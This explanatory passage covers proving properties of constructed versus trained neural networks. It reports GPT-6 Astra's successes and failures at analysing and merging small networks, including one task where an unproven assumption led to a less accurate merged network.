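Exact whole numbers also allow proofs about networks that run forever. Suppose a unit fires only when two internal clocks pulse together, one at steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the other at steps 2, 8, 14 and so on. The first pulses only at odd steps and the second only at even ones, so the unit never fires. Running the network could only show that the unit hasn't fired yet. With this kind of reasoning, GPT-6 Astra worked out that one output of a network repeats every 26,966,815,349,760 steps, although the task's rules allowed runs of only 1,024 steps.

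### Why trained networks are harder

The networks in these proofs are easier to analyse because most of their parameters are small whole numbers or simple binary fractions, few of their units are active, and they can reach only a few states. Whoever writes such a network also knows which algorithm it should follow, and therefore what to prove. Training provides none of these advantages. It usually produces parameters that are long decimals rather than multiples of a simple unit, along with many small contributions that have no known purpose. These contributions create the leftover errors that weakened Gross and colleagues' guarantees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that they did not certify any transformers.

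Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found a similar contrast when they gave GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems that involved building, changing or analysing small networks. It solved all 478 that used networks with constructed parameters. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved parameters learned in training. Most of those 241 problems also depended on photographs the model couldn't see, so the learned parameters weren't the only difficulty.

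Sometimes a trained network cannot be proved correct because it gives wrong answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained wider versions of their maze network on grids of up to 10 × 10 cells. The trained networks got about 99 per cent of cells right at that size but less than 0.2 per cent on 30 × 30 grids, while the written network is right at both sizes.

But a trained network can have features that make a proof easy. In one of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to combine parts of two trained photo classifiers into a smaller network. Many units in these parts calculate a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. GPT-6 Astra noticed that the inputs to these units are never negative, and that about 110 of the 128 units in each part have no negative parameters, because training had kept them that way. Their sums can't be negative for any possible photograph,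 so each of these units just computes a weighted sum. GPT-6 Astra could therefore merge them without seeing any photographs, and it succeeded in all 70 versions of the task.

In a related task, it assumed without proof that certain units never received negative sums. It then compared a merged version of one network with the original on 36 artificial images, and the two agreed on every one. On real photographs, the merged network's accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than the original's.
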